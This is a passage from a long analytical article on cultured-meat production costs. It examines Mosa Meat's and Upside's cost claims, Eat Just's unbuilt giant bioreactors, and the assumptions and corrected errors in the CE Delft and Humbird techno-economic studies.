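Mellon and Chow gave no past prices to check their law against. They correctly said that bioreactors, medium and growth factors were getting cheaper, but they relied on a comparison with computer chips for how fast prices would fall. The comparison is poor because chip makers sold every generation of chips at a profit, in enormous numbers, and used the money and experience to build the next, while cultured-meat companies had no such sales. Mellon and Chow also disclosed that they had invested in the sector, and the article called their fund the only public company in it.

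Agronomics made a more careful claim in November 2025, when it announced that SuperMeat, an Israeli company in which it has a stake, can produce pure cultured chicken for about $11.79 a pound "at scale", in line with premium pasture-raised chicken in the United States (Ticker, 2025). SuperMeat has no plant of that scale, so the figure is an estimate of what production would cost if it had one. That production cost is about $26 per kilogram, and by Humbird's reckoning the shop price would be roughly double that or more.

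### What a fall of 99.999% amounts to

In December 2025, Mosa Meat announced in *Securing €15M and Cracking the Cost Code* that it had cut its costs by 99.999% compared with the 2013 burger and reached a "critical cost-parity milestone". It gave no cost per kilogram. The table shows what various percentage cuts would mean for a 142-gram burger that started at €250,000.

| Fall in cost | Cost per burger | Cost per kilogram |
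|---|---|---|
| 99% | €2,500 | €17,600 |
| 99.9% | €250 | €1,760 |
| 99.99% | €25 | €176 |
| 99.999% | €2.50 | €17.60 |
| 99.9999% | €0.25 | €1.76 |

The percentages all look like near-total success, but each extra nine divides the cost by ten, so the last digits separate failure from success. Beef cost €7.60 per kilogram in February 2026, according to Bambridge-Sutton, evidently at wholesale. At that price, the same 142 grams of beef would cost €1.08. After a 100,000-fold fall, the burger still costs more than twice as much as the meat it would replace, and it misses Arthur D. Little's looser threshold for parity of €10 per kilogram. Rounding also hides large differences, since falls of 99.9986% and 99.9994% both round to 99.999% but give costs of about €25 and €11 per kilogram.

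Two months before the announcement, Verstrate had told Witte that Mosa Meat could make one burger for around €2.50, which matches the table. Friedrich makes the same calculation and arrives at about €8 a pound, but this treats the very different burgers of 2013 and 2025 as the same product. The first was a patty of cultured muscle. The new one is a hybrid of cultured beef fat and plant ingredients, according to Green Queen's *Mosa Meat Raises $17.6M, Slashes Production Costs Ahead of Cultivated Beef Launch*. Verstrate says that "just a small inclusion of animal cells" can significantly affect the result, especially the flavour.

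Some of the 100,000-fold fall therefore comes from putting fewer cells in the burger. Mosa Meat has not said how many it uses. If the plant ingredients cost €4 per kilogram and the burger is one tenth cultured fat, the plants cost about €0.51, which leaves €1.99 for 14 grams of fat, or €140 per kilogram. If the burger is 30% cultured fat, the fat costs €49 per kilogram. A burger can be cheap even when its cells are expensive, so judging whether pure cultured beef is close to price parity requires the price of the cells.

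The claim may still be true. Tim van de Rijdt, the company's chief business officer, told Green Queen that the reduction was "per burger" and applied to production happening at the time, so unlike SuperMeat's figure, it doesn't depend on a hypothetical factory. He declined to give the exact cost. Mosa Meat had also reported cutting the cost of its growth medium 80-fold in 2020 and that of its fat medium 66-fold a year later. Verstrate says the company did this by dropping some of the roughly 70 ingredients and buying others in bulk or at lower purity, and that it now gets medium from the animal-feed manufacturer Nutreco for a fraction of the pharmaceutical price. If people like a burger with a little real beef fat in it, the hybrid may be the better business. But "parity" here seems to mean a cost that suits a restaurant menu, where a burger can sell for many times the cost of its patty.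 The company was still waiting for its first approval when it made the announcement.

Upside's percentage is harder to use because its starting point is unclear. Friedrich reports Valeti as saying that the company has cut its costs by 99.99% in under a decade. If the starting point was the $18,000 a pound of 2016, the cut brings the cost to $1.80 a pound, well below the $3 to $4 Upside once aimed for. If it was Friedrich's guess of $15,000 for one nugget, and assuming the nugget weighed 20 grams, the cost is $34 a pound, still far above that target.

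Wildtype, which sells cultured salmon in the United States, puts the actual cost of its inputs at less than $10 a pound ($22 per kilogram), according to Friedrich. That figure would normally leave out the tanks and the building, and probably the staff. Wildtype's co-founder Justin Kolbeck told Friedrich that no technical breakthrough is needed and that the remaining difficulty is "a manufacturing volume problem". Zak Weston of Food System Innovations, a non-profit, has reviewed private cost models from five companies. He told Friedrich that with their present cells and medium they could reach parity or better "if produced in commercial-scale facilities". These claims deserve more weight than the 2019 curves because they start from cells and medium that exist. But they still depend on a scaling assumption, a condition that must hold for a small-scale result to be repeated at large scale, and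 outsiders can't see the models.

### Eat Just's nuggets and its giant tanks

Tastings raise a different problem. A company with investors can sell a few portions at any price it likes, so diners can't infer the cost from the menu price. Even the true cost of a demonstration may be a poor guide to the cost of routine supply if the company made the item by a method it would never use in a factory. The 2013 burger made cultured meat look absurdly expensive for that reason. The test runs that OpenAI used to present its o3 model in 2024 raise a similar question about the cost of a one-off result.

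Eat Just's nuggets, which went on sale in Singapore in December 2020, were the first cultured meat that anyone could legally buy. They showed that a company could win a food regulator's approval and sell the product to customers, when many people had doubted that either would happen soon. But Eat Just lost money on them, and the club that served them took them off the menu in 2021, citing delays in production.

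Supply remained unreliable even after the company had a second outlet. The Straits Times (2024) reported that Huber's, a Singapore bistro, served the chicken in skewers and salads from January to December 2023 and then ran out. The company's new plant in the city appeared idle when the newspaper's reporters visited in February 2024. A spokeswoman said Eat Just was evaluating its processing conditions, "unit economics" and approach to producing in Asia. In Food Processing's *Cultured Meat Hits ‘Pause’*, the chief executive, Josh Tetrick, described output at the company's Californian headquarters as "very, very small volumes" and said production in Singapore would resume that year. After more than three years of intermittent sales, the cost of regular supply was still unclear.

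Eat Just's plan for regular supply far exceeded anything it had demonstrated. In 2022 GOOD Meat, its cultured-meat division, announced that the equipment maker ABEC would design and install ten bioreactors of 250,000 litres each at a plant in the United States. Each would be ten times the size of the largest animal-cell tank Humbird had found. AgFunderNews' *Eat Just’s GOOD Meat division hasn’t paid its bills, says bioreactor co* gives the planned capacity as up to 30 million pounds of meat a year, while Food Processing puts the output of an average chicken plant at 230 million.

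To produce 30 million pounds (13.6 million kilograms) a year from ten tanks holding 2.5 million litres in total, Eat Just would have needed about 5.4 kilograms from each litre of capacity. At 100 grams of cells per litre, each tank would have had to complete 54 batches a year, or about one a week without a break. If the product were only 70% cells, like the Singapore nugget, 38 batches would have been enough. Humbird calculated that 100 grams per litre is close to the most that a tank less than a tenth as large can sustain. Eat Just was therefore proposing to run tanks nobody had tried near that limit almost all the time.

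The money ran out before anyone could test whether chicken cells can live in a 250,000-litre tank. According to AgFunderNews' *Eat Just/GOOD Meat to pay ABEC $4.4m to settle legal dispute*, Eat Just and ABEC signed their agreement in August 2021, but by November 2022 Eat Just was citing "financing hurdles" and recommending that they look at a phased approach. ABEC sued in March 2023, claiming more than $60 million for work it had already done, and Eat Just replied that ABEC had broken the contract too. Manufacturing Dive reported that Eat Just told reporters in 2024 that it was "not attempting to raise money" for a large plant for now and would concentrate on improving its process in California. It later agreed to pay ABEC $4.4 million. The episode doesn't count as a technical failure, since the tank was never tested, but it does show that the nuggets had done little to convince lenders or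 investors that the next step was safe.

### Upside's chicken fillets

On 1 July 2023 five competition winners paid a dollar each to eat Upside's chicken at Bar Crenn, a Michelin-starred restaurant in San Francisco. They had first toured the company's plant across the bay and seen its rows of steel bioreactors. Upside had said since 2021 that the plant could make 50,000 pounds of ground meat or whole cuts a year. In July 2023 CBS News quoted Valeti as saying the company could produce 50,000 to 75,000 pounds a year "right away".

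WIRED's investigation, published that September, found that the fillets came from a laboratory that was not on the tour. Former and current employees said that technicians there coated two-litre plastic bottles with pig gelatin, added chicken cells and medium, and rolled the bottles in a warm cabinet for about a week. The technicians then scraped a thin sheet of tissue from each bottle by hand and pressed the sheets together into a fillet. A current employee estimated that each bottle yielded two or three grams. The employees also said that the company's custom-made 500-litre tanks had rarely produced usable sheets and that contamination had ruined many batches.

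At that yield, the one-ounce portion that Bar Crenn served took about ten to fourteen bottles. The restaurant offered it to sixteen diners a month, which required around 150 to 230 bottles. To produce the advertised rate of more than 4,000 pounds a month this way, Upside would have needed at least 600,000 single-use bottles a month.

A company can afford such a tasting even when it can't afford to sell the meat in volume at the same cost per portion. If each portion cost, hypothetically, $1,000 in labour and materials, sixteen a month would cost $16,000, a small sum for a company that has raised $600 million. At 4,000 pounds a month, or 64,000 portions, the bill would be $64 million, and the $600 million would run out in less than ten months. Humbird told WIRED that diners ought to know about the "thousands of dollars of labor" behind each evening's chicken, whatever they paid for it.

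Upside disputed parts of this account. A spokeswoman said technicians used a custom-made spatula, not the tiny squeegee WIRED had described. Amy Chen, the chief operating officer, said the investigation contained factual errors, although WIRED says her statement did not directly address its points. Chen also said that new technologies take time, that Upside did not intend to scale up the fillet process "in its current form", and that it had already improved on some of its earlier methods.

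The Wall Street Journal had already reported on the bottles in April 2023, before the first sale, and Chen confirmed their use to a trade publication in June. Readers of the trade press could have known how Upside made the fillets, but visitors to the factory, or to the page on Upside's website about how it makes its chicken, would not have found out. One former senior employee denied that the company was trying to trick people and described "a very specific PR dance" that kept belief in the industry alive. Kateman, a supporter who runs a foundation that encourages people to eat less meat, was less forgiving. He wrote that the report disappointed him after years in which journalists had "gushed" about the company.

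The fillets were still an achievement, because growing cells into sheets is much harder than growing them loose in a tank. The US Food and Drug Administration had reviewed the process and had no further questions about its safety, and the diners WIRED described were eating real chicken tissue, with a texture one of them called incredible. But the meal could not show that the tanks on the tour could produce the same tissue, and Upside's claims about volume depended on those tanks.

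Upside's plans soon reflected the difference. Also in September 2023, it announced Rubicon, a plant near Chicago that would begin with ground products made from loose cells. SOSV, an Upside investor, wrote that the plant could add whole cuts once the tissue process was "ready at commercial scale". The regulator's review had covered only the sheets, so the company needed a new clearance for the products it hoped to mass-produce. In *The Winding Road from First Sale to Commercial Scale* (2024), UPSIDE Foods called the restaurant chicken a "small-scale" product and said it was now focused on scaling up. By then it had put Rubicon on hold. AgFunderNews' *UPSIDE Foods’ large-scale cultivated meat plant on hold* reported that the company wanted "key proof points" from a smaller site first and was now optimistic about a hybrid of plant protein and cells grown in 2,000-litre tanks.

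## The CE Delft study: how a model reached the price of ordinary meat

Advocates who wanted firmer evidence than a prototype price could cite a study that the consultancy CE Delft carried out for GFI. In *TEA of cultivated meat*, Vergeer, Sinke and Odegard (2021) modelled a factory running in 2030 and lowered the estimated cost per kilogram in steps from $22,423 to $5.66. They published most of their assumptions, so anyone could check the steps, and about six months later someone noticed that one of them was physically impossible.

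### The plant and its starting point

Sixteen companies and institutes supplied data, including Mosa Meat, SuperMeat, Wildtype, and firms that sell medium, tanks and engineering advice. CE Delft asked them what they could already do and what they expected to do later. It did not share the raw figures with GFI.

The model factory makes 10,000 tonnes a year of a paste similar to very finely ground meat. Cells multiply in 130 stirred tanks of 10,000 litres each, then mature on scaffolds in 430 smaller perfusion reactors, which keep fresh medium flowing past the cells. The plant costs $450 million and employs about 200 people. In September 2021, Joe Fassler wrote an article in The Counter that brought the doubts about cultured meat to a wide audience. He pointed out that the plant would need nearly a third as much tank volume as the entire biopharmaceutical industry had, and would produce about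 0.02 percent of America's meat.

The table gives the cost per kilogram after each step, in the original study and in the version CE Delft corrected that November. Each row from the fourth onward includes all the savings from the rows above it.

| Assumption | February 2021 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Current prices, expensive recipe for the medium | $22,423 | $22,421 |
| Current prices, middle recipe | $1,707 | $1,708 |
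| Current prices, cheap recipe | $149 | $150 |
| Growth factors 1,000 times cheaper | $116 | $116 |
| Other proteins 100 times cheaper, and a fifth as much of them | $17.42 | $17.72 |
| Payback over 30 years instead of 4 | $7.74 | $8.04 |
| Four times as many cells per millilitre | $6.52 | removed |
| Production runs 25% shorter | $5.74 | $7.16 |
| Larger cells | $5.66 | $6.43 |

The study's benchmark for producing ordinary meat is about $2 per kilogram, so even the lowest figure for cultured meat is nearly three times as high. GFI claimed that cultured meat could compete with "some" conventional meats, which is easier to defend.

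The recipes differ mainly in albumin, a blood protein that helps keep cells healthy. The expensive recipe uses 50 grams of albumin and similar proteins per kilogram of meat, at $400 a gram, or $20,000 in total. The cheap recipe uses one gram at about $99. Companies disagreed about how much albumin their cells needed, so a wide range was reasonable. But CE Delft calculated all the later savings from the cheap recipe and never explained this choice, as Dullaghan and Zhang point out in *Cultured meat*, their comparison of three cost studies for Rethink Priorities. Applying the same two cuts in protein costs to the middle recipe gives about $22 instead of $17, and applying them to the expensive recipe gives about $74.

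### Cheaper proteins and a bag of fertilizer

The cheap recipe uses only a tenth of a milligram of growth factors per kilogram of meat, but at an average of $331,000 a gram, they still cost $33. At a thousandth of that price, they would cost three cents. Vergeer and colleagues reasoned that growth factors are proteins, like the enzymes that microbes already make very cheaply for food processing and paper mills. With enough demand, they argued, manufacturers could make growth factors the same way, perhaps for $4 a gram. This argument came from an analysis by Liz Specht, a scientist at GFI, the study's client.

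Huw Hughes, a consultant who plans cell-culture plants, complained to The Counter that there was "no explanation as to how or why" such costs would fall. That is a little unfair, because the comparison with enzymes is a brief explanation. Humbird, who was far more pessimistic about cultured meat, also expected a steep fall. According to Rethink Priorities, Humbird priced the growth factor FGF2 at $69 to $812 a gram, whereas CE Delft's current price was at least $1.3 million. Dullaghan and Zhang add that few people had tried to make growth factors cheap, because only cultured meat needs them to be. Of the study's large assumptions, this one has held up best. After both protein cuts, the study's medium costs about ten cents a litre, and Arthur D. Little's recent figure of €0.20 is not far off.

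Spending less on albumin and the other proteins saves $99, three times as much as spending less on growth factors, but the evidence for it is weaker. For the hundredfold fall in price, the study cites "credible industry sources" without naming them. Elliot Swartz, GFI's lead scientist on cultured meat, offered a better reason for optimism in FoodNavigator-USA's *When will cell-cultured meat reach price parity with conventional meat?* (2021). Laboratories routinely grow some stem cells without albumin, so producers may be able to leave it out.

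Amino acids looked cheap from the start, partly because of a mistake. The cheap recipe gets three quarters of them from hydrolysate, which is plant protein broken down into amino acids and short fragments. Vergeer and colleagues priced it at $0.40 per kilogram, citing in a footnote a listing on the online marketplace Alibaba with "Organic Fertilizer" in its title. Fassler asked the seller whether the powder was suitable for pharmaceutical use. She replied that it was organic fertilizer, though she thought it would be suitable as an additive in animal feed.

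The exchange was embarrassing, but correcting the hydrolysate price hardly changed the result. The recipe uses less than 200 grams of hydrolysate per kilogram of meat, and when CE Delft switched to a food-grade price of $2.00, the total rose by 29 cents. Whether animal cells will thrive on hydrolysate at all matters far more. Humbird thought contaminants and variation between batches might rule it out, and calculated that buying amino acids individually would add about $8 per pound of meat, or nearly $18 per kilogram. CE Delft's corrected figure for all amino acids is 53 cents. Settling the disagreement will require growing cells on hydrolysate at scale.

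### Thirty years to get the money back

Once the proteins are cheap, the plant itself is the largest cost. Vergeer and colleagues wrote that commercial investors typically want their money back within four years. They then replaced four years with thirty, the lifetime of the plant. The calculation is a simple division:

$450 million / (4 years × 10 million kg) = $11.25 per kg

$450 million / (30 years × 10 million kg) = $1.50 per kg

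This takes the total from $17.42 to $7.74 without any change to the cells, the tanks or the medium.

A thirty-year payback includes no interest. The investors put in $450 million and receive $15 million a year, so after thirty years they have only recovered their original investment. If they wanted a return of 7.5% over the same period, the yearly-charge formula from the first section gives $3.81 per kilogram instead of $1.50, which raises the total to about $10. At that rate, the $15 million yearly payments are worth about $177 million today, which is about $273 million, or three fifths, less than the investors put in. According to the study, payback time ignores when the money arrives but is good enough for a rough estimate.

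A four-year payback period, on the other hand, is a harsh requirement. On Humbird's terms of ten years at 7.5%, the plant would add $6.56 per kilogram, for a total of about $12.70. A reader who accepts the rest of the model could reasonably defend any total from $10 to $17, but getting below $8 requires a subsidy.

CE Delft states in its summary that required returns must be "much lower than common practice", and the report gives reasons why they might be. Investors may care about animals or the climate, early builders may gain valuable experience, and governments or charities may cover part of the cost. Fassler read this as an admission that cultured meat would probably need public or philanthropic money to compete. That seems right, although Fassler also noted that ordinary meat gets subsidies.

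Zhang objected that a thirty-year payback also means using the same equipment for thirty years in a new field. The study lists rapid technical progress among the reasons for investors to be patient, but such progress would also make the first plant obsolete sooner.

### A tank with no room for liquid

The remaining steps get more meat out of the same equipment. Shorter runs need less medium and fewer reactors but, according to the study, produce less mature meat. Packing more cells into each millilitre, or growing larger cells, reduces the number of stirred tanks needed. The error came from combining the higher cell count with the larger cells.

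A millilitre is a cube one centimetre, or 10,000 micrometres, on each side, so it holds 10¹² cubic micrometres. The share of a tank that cells fill is

share filled = cells per millilitre × volume of one cell / 10¹²

- Starting values: 50 million cells of 3,500 cubic micrometres fill 17.5%.
- After the density step: 200 million cells of 3,500 cubic micrometres fill 70%.
- After the larger-cells step: 200 million cells of 5,000 cubic micrometres fill 100%.

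In the study's cheapest scenario, cells fill the entire tank, leaving no liquid to bring them food or oxygen. The step that increased cell density had already gone far beyond the 25% that Humbird considers the practical limit.

Zhang, who had no training in the field, found the mistake while comparing cost studies, and Rethink Priorities told CE Delft. According to GFI's account in FoodNavigator-USA, an external reviewer pointed it out in August 2021. In the November correction, Vergeer and colleagues called the combination "physically impossible", removed the density step and got $6.43. They wrote that their qualitative conclusions had not changed. In the corrected version, 50 million cells per millilitre, each of 5,000 cubic micrometres, fill exactly 25% of the tank, so the lowest-cost case is now right at Humbird's limit.

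Without the hydrolysate correction, this basic error accounts for only about 50 cents of the increase. Much of the reason is that the thirty-year payback had already made tanks so cheap that needing fewer of them saved hardly anything. With a four-year payback, the two corrections together raise the final cost from $11.04 to $13.40.

### Assumptions that never became scenarios

A reader who rejects the thirty-year payback can look at the row before it to see what the meat costs without that assumption. Other assumptions apply to every row, so no row shows what the meat would cost if they were wrong.

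CE Delft's largest assumption was about hygiene. It assumed a food-grade plant with steam-sterilised tanks but no clean rooms. The correction defends this by pointing out that some amino acid producers also have to worry about contamination and manage without drug-industry standards. But those producers grow microbes that divide fast enough to outgrow many contaminants, which animal cells can't do. Paul Wood, the former drug-company executive, told The Counter that a plant would need pharmaceutical conditions whatever regulators allowed, because the process itself would require them. Swartz thought nobody yet knew. The Counter estimated that the plant could easily cost more than $1 billion if Humbird's specifications proved necessary. At $1 billion and a four-year payback, the plant alone would add $25 per kilogram to the cost of the meat.

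More than half of the $450 million pays for perfusion reactors that, by the study's own account, nobody had built at commercial scale. The parameter list has no allowance for batches lost to contamination. The cheap recipe supplies only about 266 grams of amino acids, sugar and protein for each kilogram of meat. Since that kilogram contains 230 grams of dry matter, the cells have very little left to burn for energy.

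Zhang called the report and its publicity "a textbook exercise in motivated reasoning" because the errors seemed to favour a low cost for cultured meat. The two errors CE Delft corrected did lower the estimate, but some of its other assumptions raised it. CE Delft assumed heavy use of electricity for cooling and no recycling of medium. In the baseline plant, electricity alone comes to about $2 per kilogram, as much as the benchmark for ordinary meat.

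Scaling assumptions usually go unstated because spreadsheets don't check for them. A company measures a cell density in a small vessel, and a modeller enters it for a 10,000-litre tank. Or one company reports dense cultures, another reports large cells, and the modeller assumes both in the same tank. Each number is genuine, but no culture has ever achieved them together. CE Delft's report did contain a warning, forty pages in. Its annex graded every input for quality and listed the maximum cell density as company data extrapolated to a larger scale, with no independent cross-check.

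Even when the assumptions are compatible, the chance that all of them hold is lower than the chance of any single one holding. If each of the six cost-cutting steps in the original study had an 80% chance of coming true by 2030, independently of the rest, the chance of all six would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The chance of the first three, which bring the cost below $8, would be 51%. CE Delft called its steps feasible but gave no probabilities. It didn't need them to work out what would have to change, but anyone using the result as a forecast does.

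### The same density, used openly

In their *Techno-economic assessment of animal cell-based meat*, Risner and colleagues (2020) at the University of California, Davis, had already used a density of 200 million cells per millilitre and a cell volume of 5,000 cubic micrometres. The CE Delft study cites that paper for its $2 benchmark. Risner and colleagues modelled a much larger output than the CE Delft study did, 121,000 tonnes of beef cells a year, and priced only the main bioreactors and their inputs. Rethink Priorities describes their four scenarios.

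With existing methods and prices, the meat cost $437,000 per kilogram. Halving the price of growth factors, speeding up cell division and packing the cells more tightly brought it to $57,200. Making growth factors free brought it only to $44,500, because other ingredients were still expensive. The last scenario reached $1.95 by assuming that growth factors and the other costly ingredients were free, and that cells divided three times as fast as in the first scenario, matured six times as fast, used a tenth of the glucose and filled the whole tank.

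Risner and colleagues knew that full tanks were biologically implausible. They explained that the figure stood in for any future invention that might fuse cells together and supply them through something like blood vessels. They concluded that cultured meat would have to approach or surpass known technical limits to make money as a commodity. They used that density to show how much has to go right before the price reaches $2, whereas CE Delft treated it as one more efficiency gain and gave it a date.

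### How "feasible if" became "will"

Vergeer and colleagues warned readers not to treat their results as "the truth", and wrote that costs close to the benchmark were feasible if nearly every part of the business improved. GFI announced the work in *New studies show cultivated meat can have massive environmental benefits*, whose full headline added that the meat could be "cost-competitive by 2030". Further down, GFI explained that the figure comes from the lowest-cost scenario and depends on relaxed payback periods. In GFI's *New studies further the case for cultivated meat over conventional meat*, Odegard, one of the study's authors, called the technology "achievable" and "cost-competitive" without mentioning the financing.

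Journalists shortened it again, leaving out conditions without inventing anything. Just Food's *Cell based meat could be cost competitive by 2030* kept the "could". Reason's *Cultivated Meat Projected To Be Cheaper Than Conventional Beef by 2030* turned the scenario into a projection. Green Queen's headline, *Cultivated Meat Has 92% Lower Climate Impact & Will Reach Price Parity*, gave 2030 as the date, although the article attributed the price to a "best-case scenario".

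The Good Food Institute (GFI) later defended the study in a statement on cost analyses, arguing that such models should be used to guide research and cannot determine whether an industry will succeed. It adds that CE Delft had data from cultured-meat companies, while Humbird relied on public literature about drug manufacture, where the cells are a waste product and nobody has tried to grow as many as possible cheaply. Drug makers also have little reason to economise on equipment when one batch can be worth millions. These are fair objections to reading Humbird's figures as a permanent limit. But if early models can't show that cultured meat will fail, they also can't show that it will be cost-competitive by 2030, which is what GFI had used the CE Delft study to argue to governments.

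The company data were less of an advantage than they sound, because the companies had an interest in looking promising and many of their figures were expectations. GFI's statement also cites recent drug-industry processes that reach 10 to 100 times the old density of about three million cells per millilitre. But we can't tell from that figure how much of the tank the cells fill unless we also know their size, and the same omission had led to an error in CE Delft's study.

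GFI's *A summary of key findings and future directions* (2021) lists high-density cell culture among the features critical to competitive costs. In June 2021, on an invitation-only video call, Ricardo San Martin, who directs a laboratory for meat alternatives at the University of California, Berkeley, asked Bruce Friedrich for even a hint that any company had found a way past the known limits on cell density. According to San Martin and another person on the call, whose accounts appear in The Counter, Friedrich would neither confirm nor deny it, and referred him to the money investors had put in and to the scenarios in the CE Delft study. The cheapest of those scenarios assumed that the cells filled the entire tank.

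## The Humbird study: an independent cost analysis and how it has held up

In December 2020, two months before CE Delft published its study, David Humbird, a process engineer in Colorado, released a report that included a calculation of how many animal cells a tank can hold. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker in San Francisco, had paid him to judge whether cultured meat could replace a measurable amount of ordinary meat. A scientific journal published a shorter version in June 2021.

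Humbird defined "measurable" as 100,000 tonnes of cells a year, enough for ten million people to eat ten kilograms each. He had no confidentiality agreement with any cultured-meat company, so he could publish his whole calculation as a spreadsheet. But because he had little contact with those companies, he had to model a generic mammalian cell, relying heavily on data about the hamster cells that drug companies use.

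### Baker's yeast with an animal cell's handicaps

Humbird first modelled a plant that grows baker's yeast, which factories already produce cheaply by the tonne, and got a cost of $1.89 per kilogram of dry yeast. Yeast sells for $2.20 to $2.80, so the method seems to work. He then gave the yeast in the model three limitations of animal cells. It divides every 24 hours instead of every three and a half, grows in tanks of 20 cubic metres instead of 200, and gets a sixth as much oxygen. The plant still costs about $70 million to build but makes only a tenth as much yeast, so the cost rises to $12.90 per kilogram of dry yeast. Wet cells are 70% water, so that is $3.87 per kilogram of wet cell mass.

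The $12.90 figure is a lower bound based on favorable assumptions. The hypothetical yeast still feeds on molasses and ammonia, which account for only 93 cents of the total, and it tolerates its own waste. Animal cells need amino acids, stop growing when their waste builds up, and require a much cleaner plant. Humbird had not yet added these costs.

### Oxygen, ammonia and carbon dioxide

Cells in a tank breathe oxygen that dissolves out of rising bubbles. The amount each litre of liquid receives per hour is

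oxygen supply = *k* × (*C*ₛ − *C*)

*C*ₛ is the most oxygen the liquid can hold, *C* is the amount dissolved in it, and *k* rises with stirring and bubbling. A gram of Humbird's cells uses about 4.3 milligrams of oxygen an hour, so dividing the oxygen supply by that figure gives the number of grams a litre can support. With ordinary air in a 20,000-litre tank, a litre can support about 50 grams of cells. Operators can't raise that limit by bubbling harder, because bursting bubbles kill cells, but they can replace the air with gas that is 90% oxygen, which raises *C*ₛ about fourfold.

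Even with enough oxygen, ammonia soon stops the cells from growing. Fast-growing animal cells burn some of their amino acids for energy and release ammonia, which slows growth at about 5 millimoles per litre. In Humbird's simulation, an ordinary cell line reaches that level at 7 grams of cells per litre, when the tank is still more than 99% liquid. No food plant could pay for itself at that density. He therefore assumed an improved cell that releases 94% less ammonia for the same growth, which reaches 110 grams per litre. He chose the efficiency at which ammonia and carbon dioxide would stop growth at the same moment in a 20,000-litre tank, rather than taking the improved cell from a laboratory.

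Cells give off about one molecule of carbon dioxide for every molecule of oxygen they use, so a better metabolism doesn't help with carbon dioxide. Only more bubbling removes it. Carbon dioxide builds up in larger tanks, which lowers the maximum cell density to about 70 grams per litre at 200,000 litres. Humbird found that costs were lowest with tanks of about 50,000 litres. If he is right, Eat Just's planned 250,000-litre tanks would have been too big to be economical even if they had worked.

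### Thirty-seven dollars a kilogram

The main design is a plant with 24 production tanks of 20,000 litres each. It costs $328 million, employs 95 people and makes 6,800 tonnes of cells a year, so about fifteen plants would supply the 100,000 tonnes. The table shows Humbird's estimated cost per kilogram of wet cell mass in the main design, then with soy as the protein source, and finally with ordinary cells in place of the improved ones.

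| Cost per kg | Main design | Fed on soy | Ordinary cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amino acids and sugar | $19.08 | $3.39 | $18.24 |
| Growth factors | $3.13 | $3.12 | $4.60 |
| Filters, power, water | $1.79 | $1.74 | $27.08 |
| Labour | $1.45 | $1.42 | $20.70 |
| Tanks | $3.60 | $3.56 | $55.09 |
| Buildings | $3.08 | $3.11 | $43.37 |
| Rest of plant | $4.65 | $4.66 | $67.48 |
| Total | $36.79 | $21.00 | $236.58 |

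Even the $37 figure, usually cited as the pessimists' number, depends on a cell that nobody had shown to exist. Without that cell, the same tanks produce 6% as much meat, so fixed costs per kilogram rise sharply. Humbird also costed a perfusion plant, which uses filters to hold the cells in the tank. The cells reach almost twice the density, but the tanks have to be small and the filters are expensive, so the total comes to $51.

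Amino acids make up half the cost of the main design, and their prices came from a curve. Humbird plotted the prices of different amino acids against the amounts sold each year and fitted a line:

price per kg = $4,470 × (tonnes sold per year)^(−0.563)

When the market is ten times larger, the price is nearly three quarters lower. The world makes 2.3 million tonnes of the amino acid lysine a year, almost all of it for animal feed. Humbird thought feed-grade lysine was too impure for cell culture, so he treated cell-grade lysine as a new product with sales of 2,000 tonnes. At that volume, the curve gives a price of $62 per kilogram.

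The soy column replaces most of the purified amino acids with hydrolysate, the broken-down plant protein that CE Delft also relied on. Humbird estimated its price at $2 per kilogram of amino acids, based on the cost of soybean meal and enzymes. Soy contains too little of two amino acids, so producers would still have to buy those separately. This was the only version to come in under his target of $25, but he called its assumptions speculative because no hydrolysate could yet replace a complete medium. He concluded that affordable cultured meat needs both a more efficient cell and a cheap hydrolysate, and that even the two together might not be enough.

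### Amino acids turned out to be cheaper

Five years later, Gibbons, Bess and Swartz compared the curve with real prices in *Amino acid cost and supply chain analysis for cultivated meat* (2025). They gathered information from 25 companies and experts, including eight cultured-meat producers, and collected quotes from suppliers. GFI published the analysis and employs two of its three authors, and the third is a consultant in the field. None of them is neutral, but supplier quotes are better evidence than a curve fitted to other products.

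Gibbons and colleagues estimate that food-grade lysine costs $4 to $11 per kilogram, compared with Humbird's $62. The Unjournal describes his prices as two to ten times too high overall, but the error varies widely by amino acid. His leucine price is more than ten times the top of the new range, while his serine price may be only one and a half times the new estimate. People interviewed by Gibbons's team thought his figures looked more like drug-industry prices.

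In Humbird's recipe, the improved cells need about 260 grams of amino acids per kilogram of meat. At the new food-grade prices, these would cost between $2.60 and $5.30 instead of $19. The total for the main design would fall from $37 to between $20 and $23, about the same as the soy version, so Humbird was wrong to call cheap hydrolysate a necessary condition. But even if amino acids were free, the cells would cost almost $18 per kilogram, more than twice the wholesale price of beef.

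The new prices also differ somewhat from market prices. Gibbons and colleagues set the bottom of their range 25% below the lowest quote they received and the top 25% above the highest. They also assume that a kilogram of meat could take 200 to 650 grams of amino acids. If the cells are wasteful and prices are high, the amino acids cost more than $10 per kilogram of meat. Today's quotes also can't show what a large industry would pay. Producing 250,000 tonnes of cultured meat, about 500 times what the industry could make in 2025, would take at least 7,400 tonnes of serine a year, while the world now makes perhaps 400. Humbird had warned that the cultured meat industry could not grow unless amino acid production grew with it, and GFI's analysis supports him on that point.

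Humbird was also right to be cautious about hydrolysates. Gibbons and colleagues compared 50 plant, yeast and algal materials and found that none could practically supply all the amino acids by itself. Blends covered up to 60% of the requirement. Companies complained that batches varied and clogged their filters, and Gibbons's team does not expect the first products to rely on hydrolysates.

Several companies say they have cut the price of growth medium to around $0.20 per litre, and one says $0.07, but the cost of the meat also depends on how much medium it takes. According to Gibbons and colleagues, a kilogram of meat may take from 28 to 183 litres, depending on how rich the medium is and how well the cells use it. At $0.20 per litre, the medium would cost between $5.60 and $36.60 per kilogram of meat.

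The first part of Humbird's sceptical study to fail was therefore an extrapolated price curve, the same kind of evidence Tubb and Seba had used to predict cheap beef by 2025. Humbird's curve was based on real sales and theirs mostly wasn't, but both assumed that the price of a product nobody was yet buying would follow the pattern of other products.

### Objections about tanks, cells and customers

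Scientists at the Good Food Institute had made a longer list of objections soon after the study appeared. Their *Preliminary review of technical assumptions within the Humbird analysis* praises the study as thorough but disputes much of it. Some of the objections would change the study's result less than one might expect.

One objection concerns the price of equipment. Risner and colleagues had priced a 20,000-litre tank at $1 million, whereas Humbird put it at $1.5 million, and the reviewers expected mass production to make tanks cheaper still. But all the tanks together add only $3.60 to the cost of a kilogram, so a one-third discount would save $1.20. The reviewers also cited forecasts that the price of growth factors could fall a thousandfold within five years. Growth factors add $3.13 per kilogram in the main design, so even that fall could save no more than $3.13.

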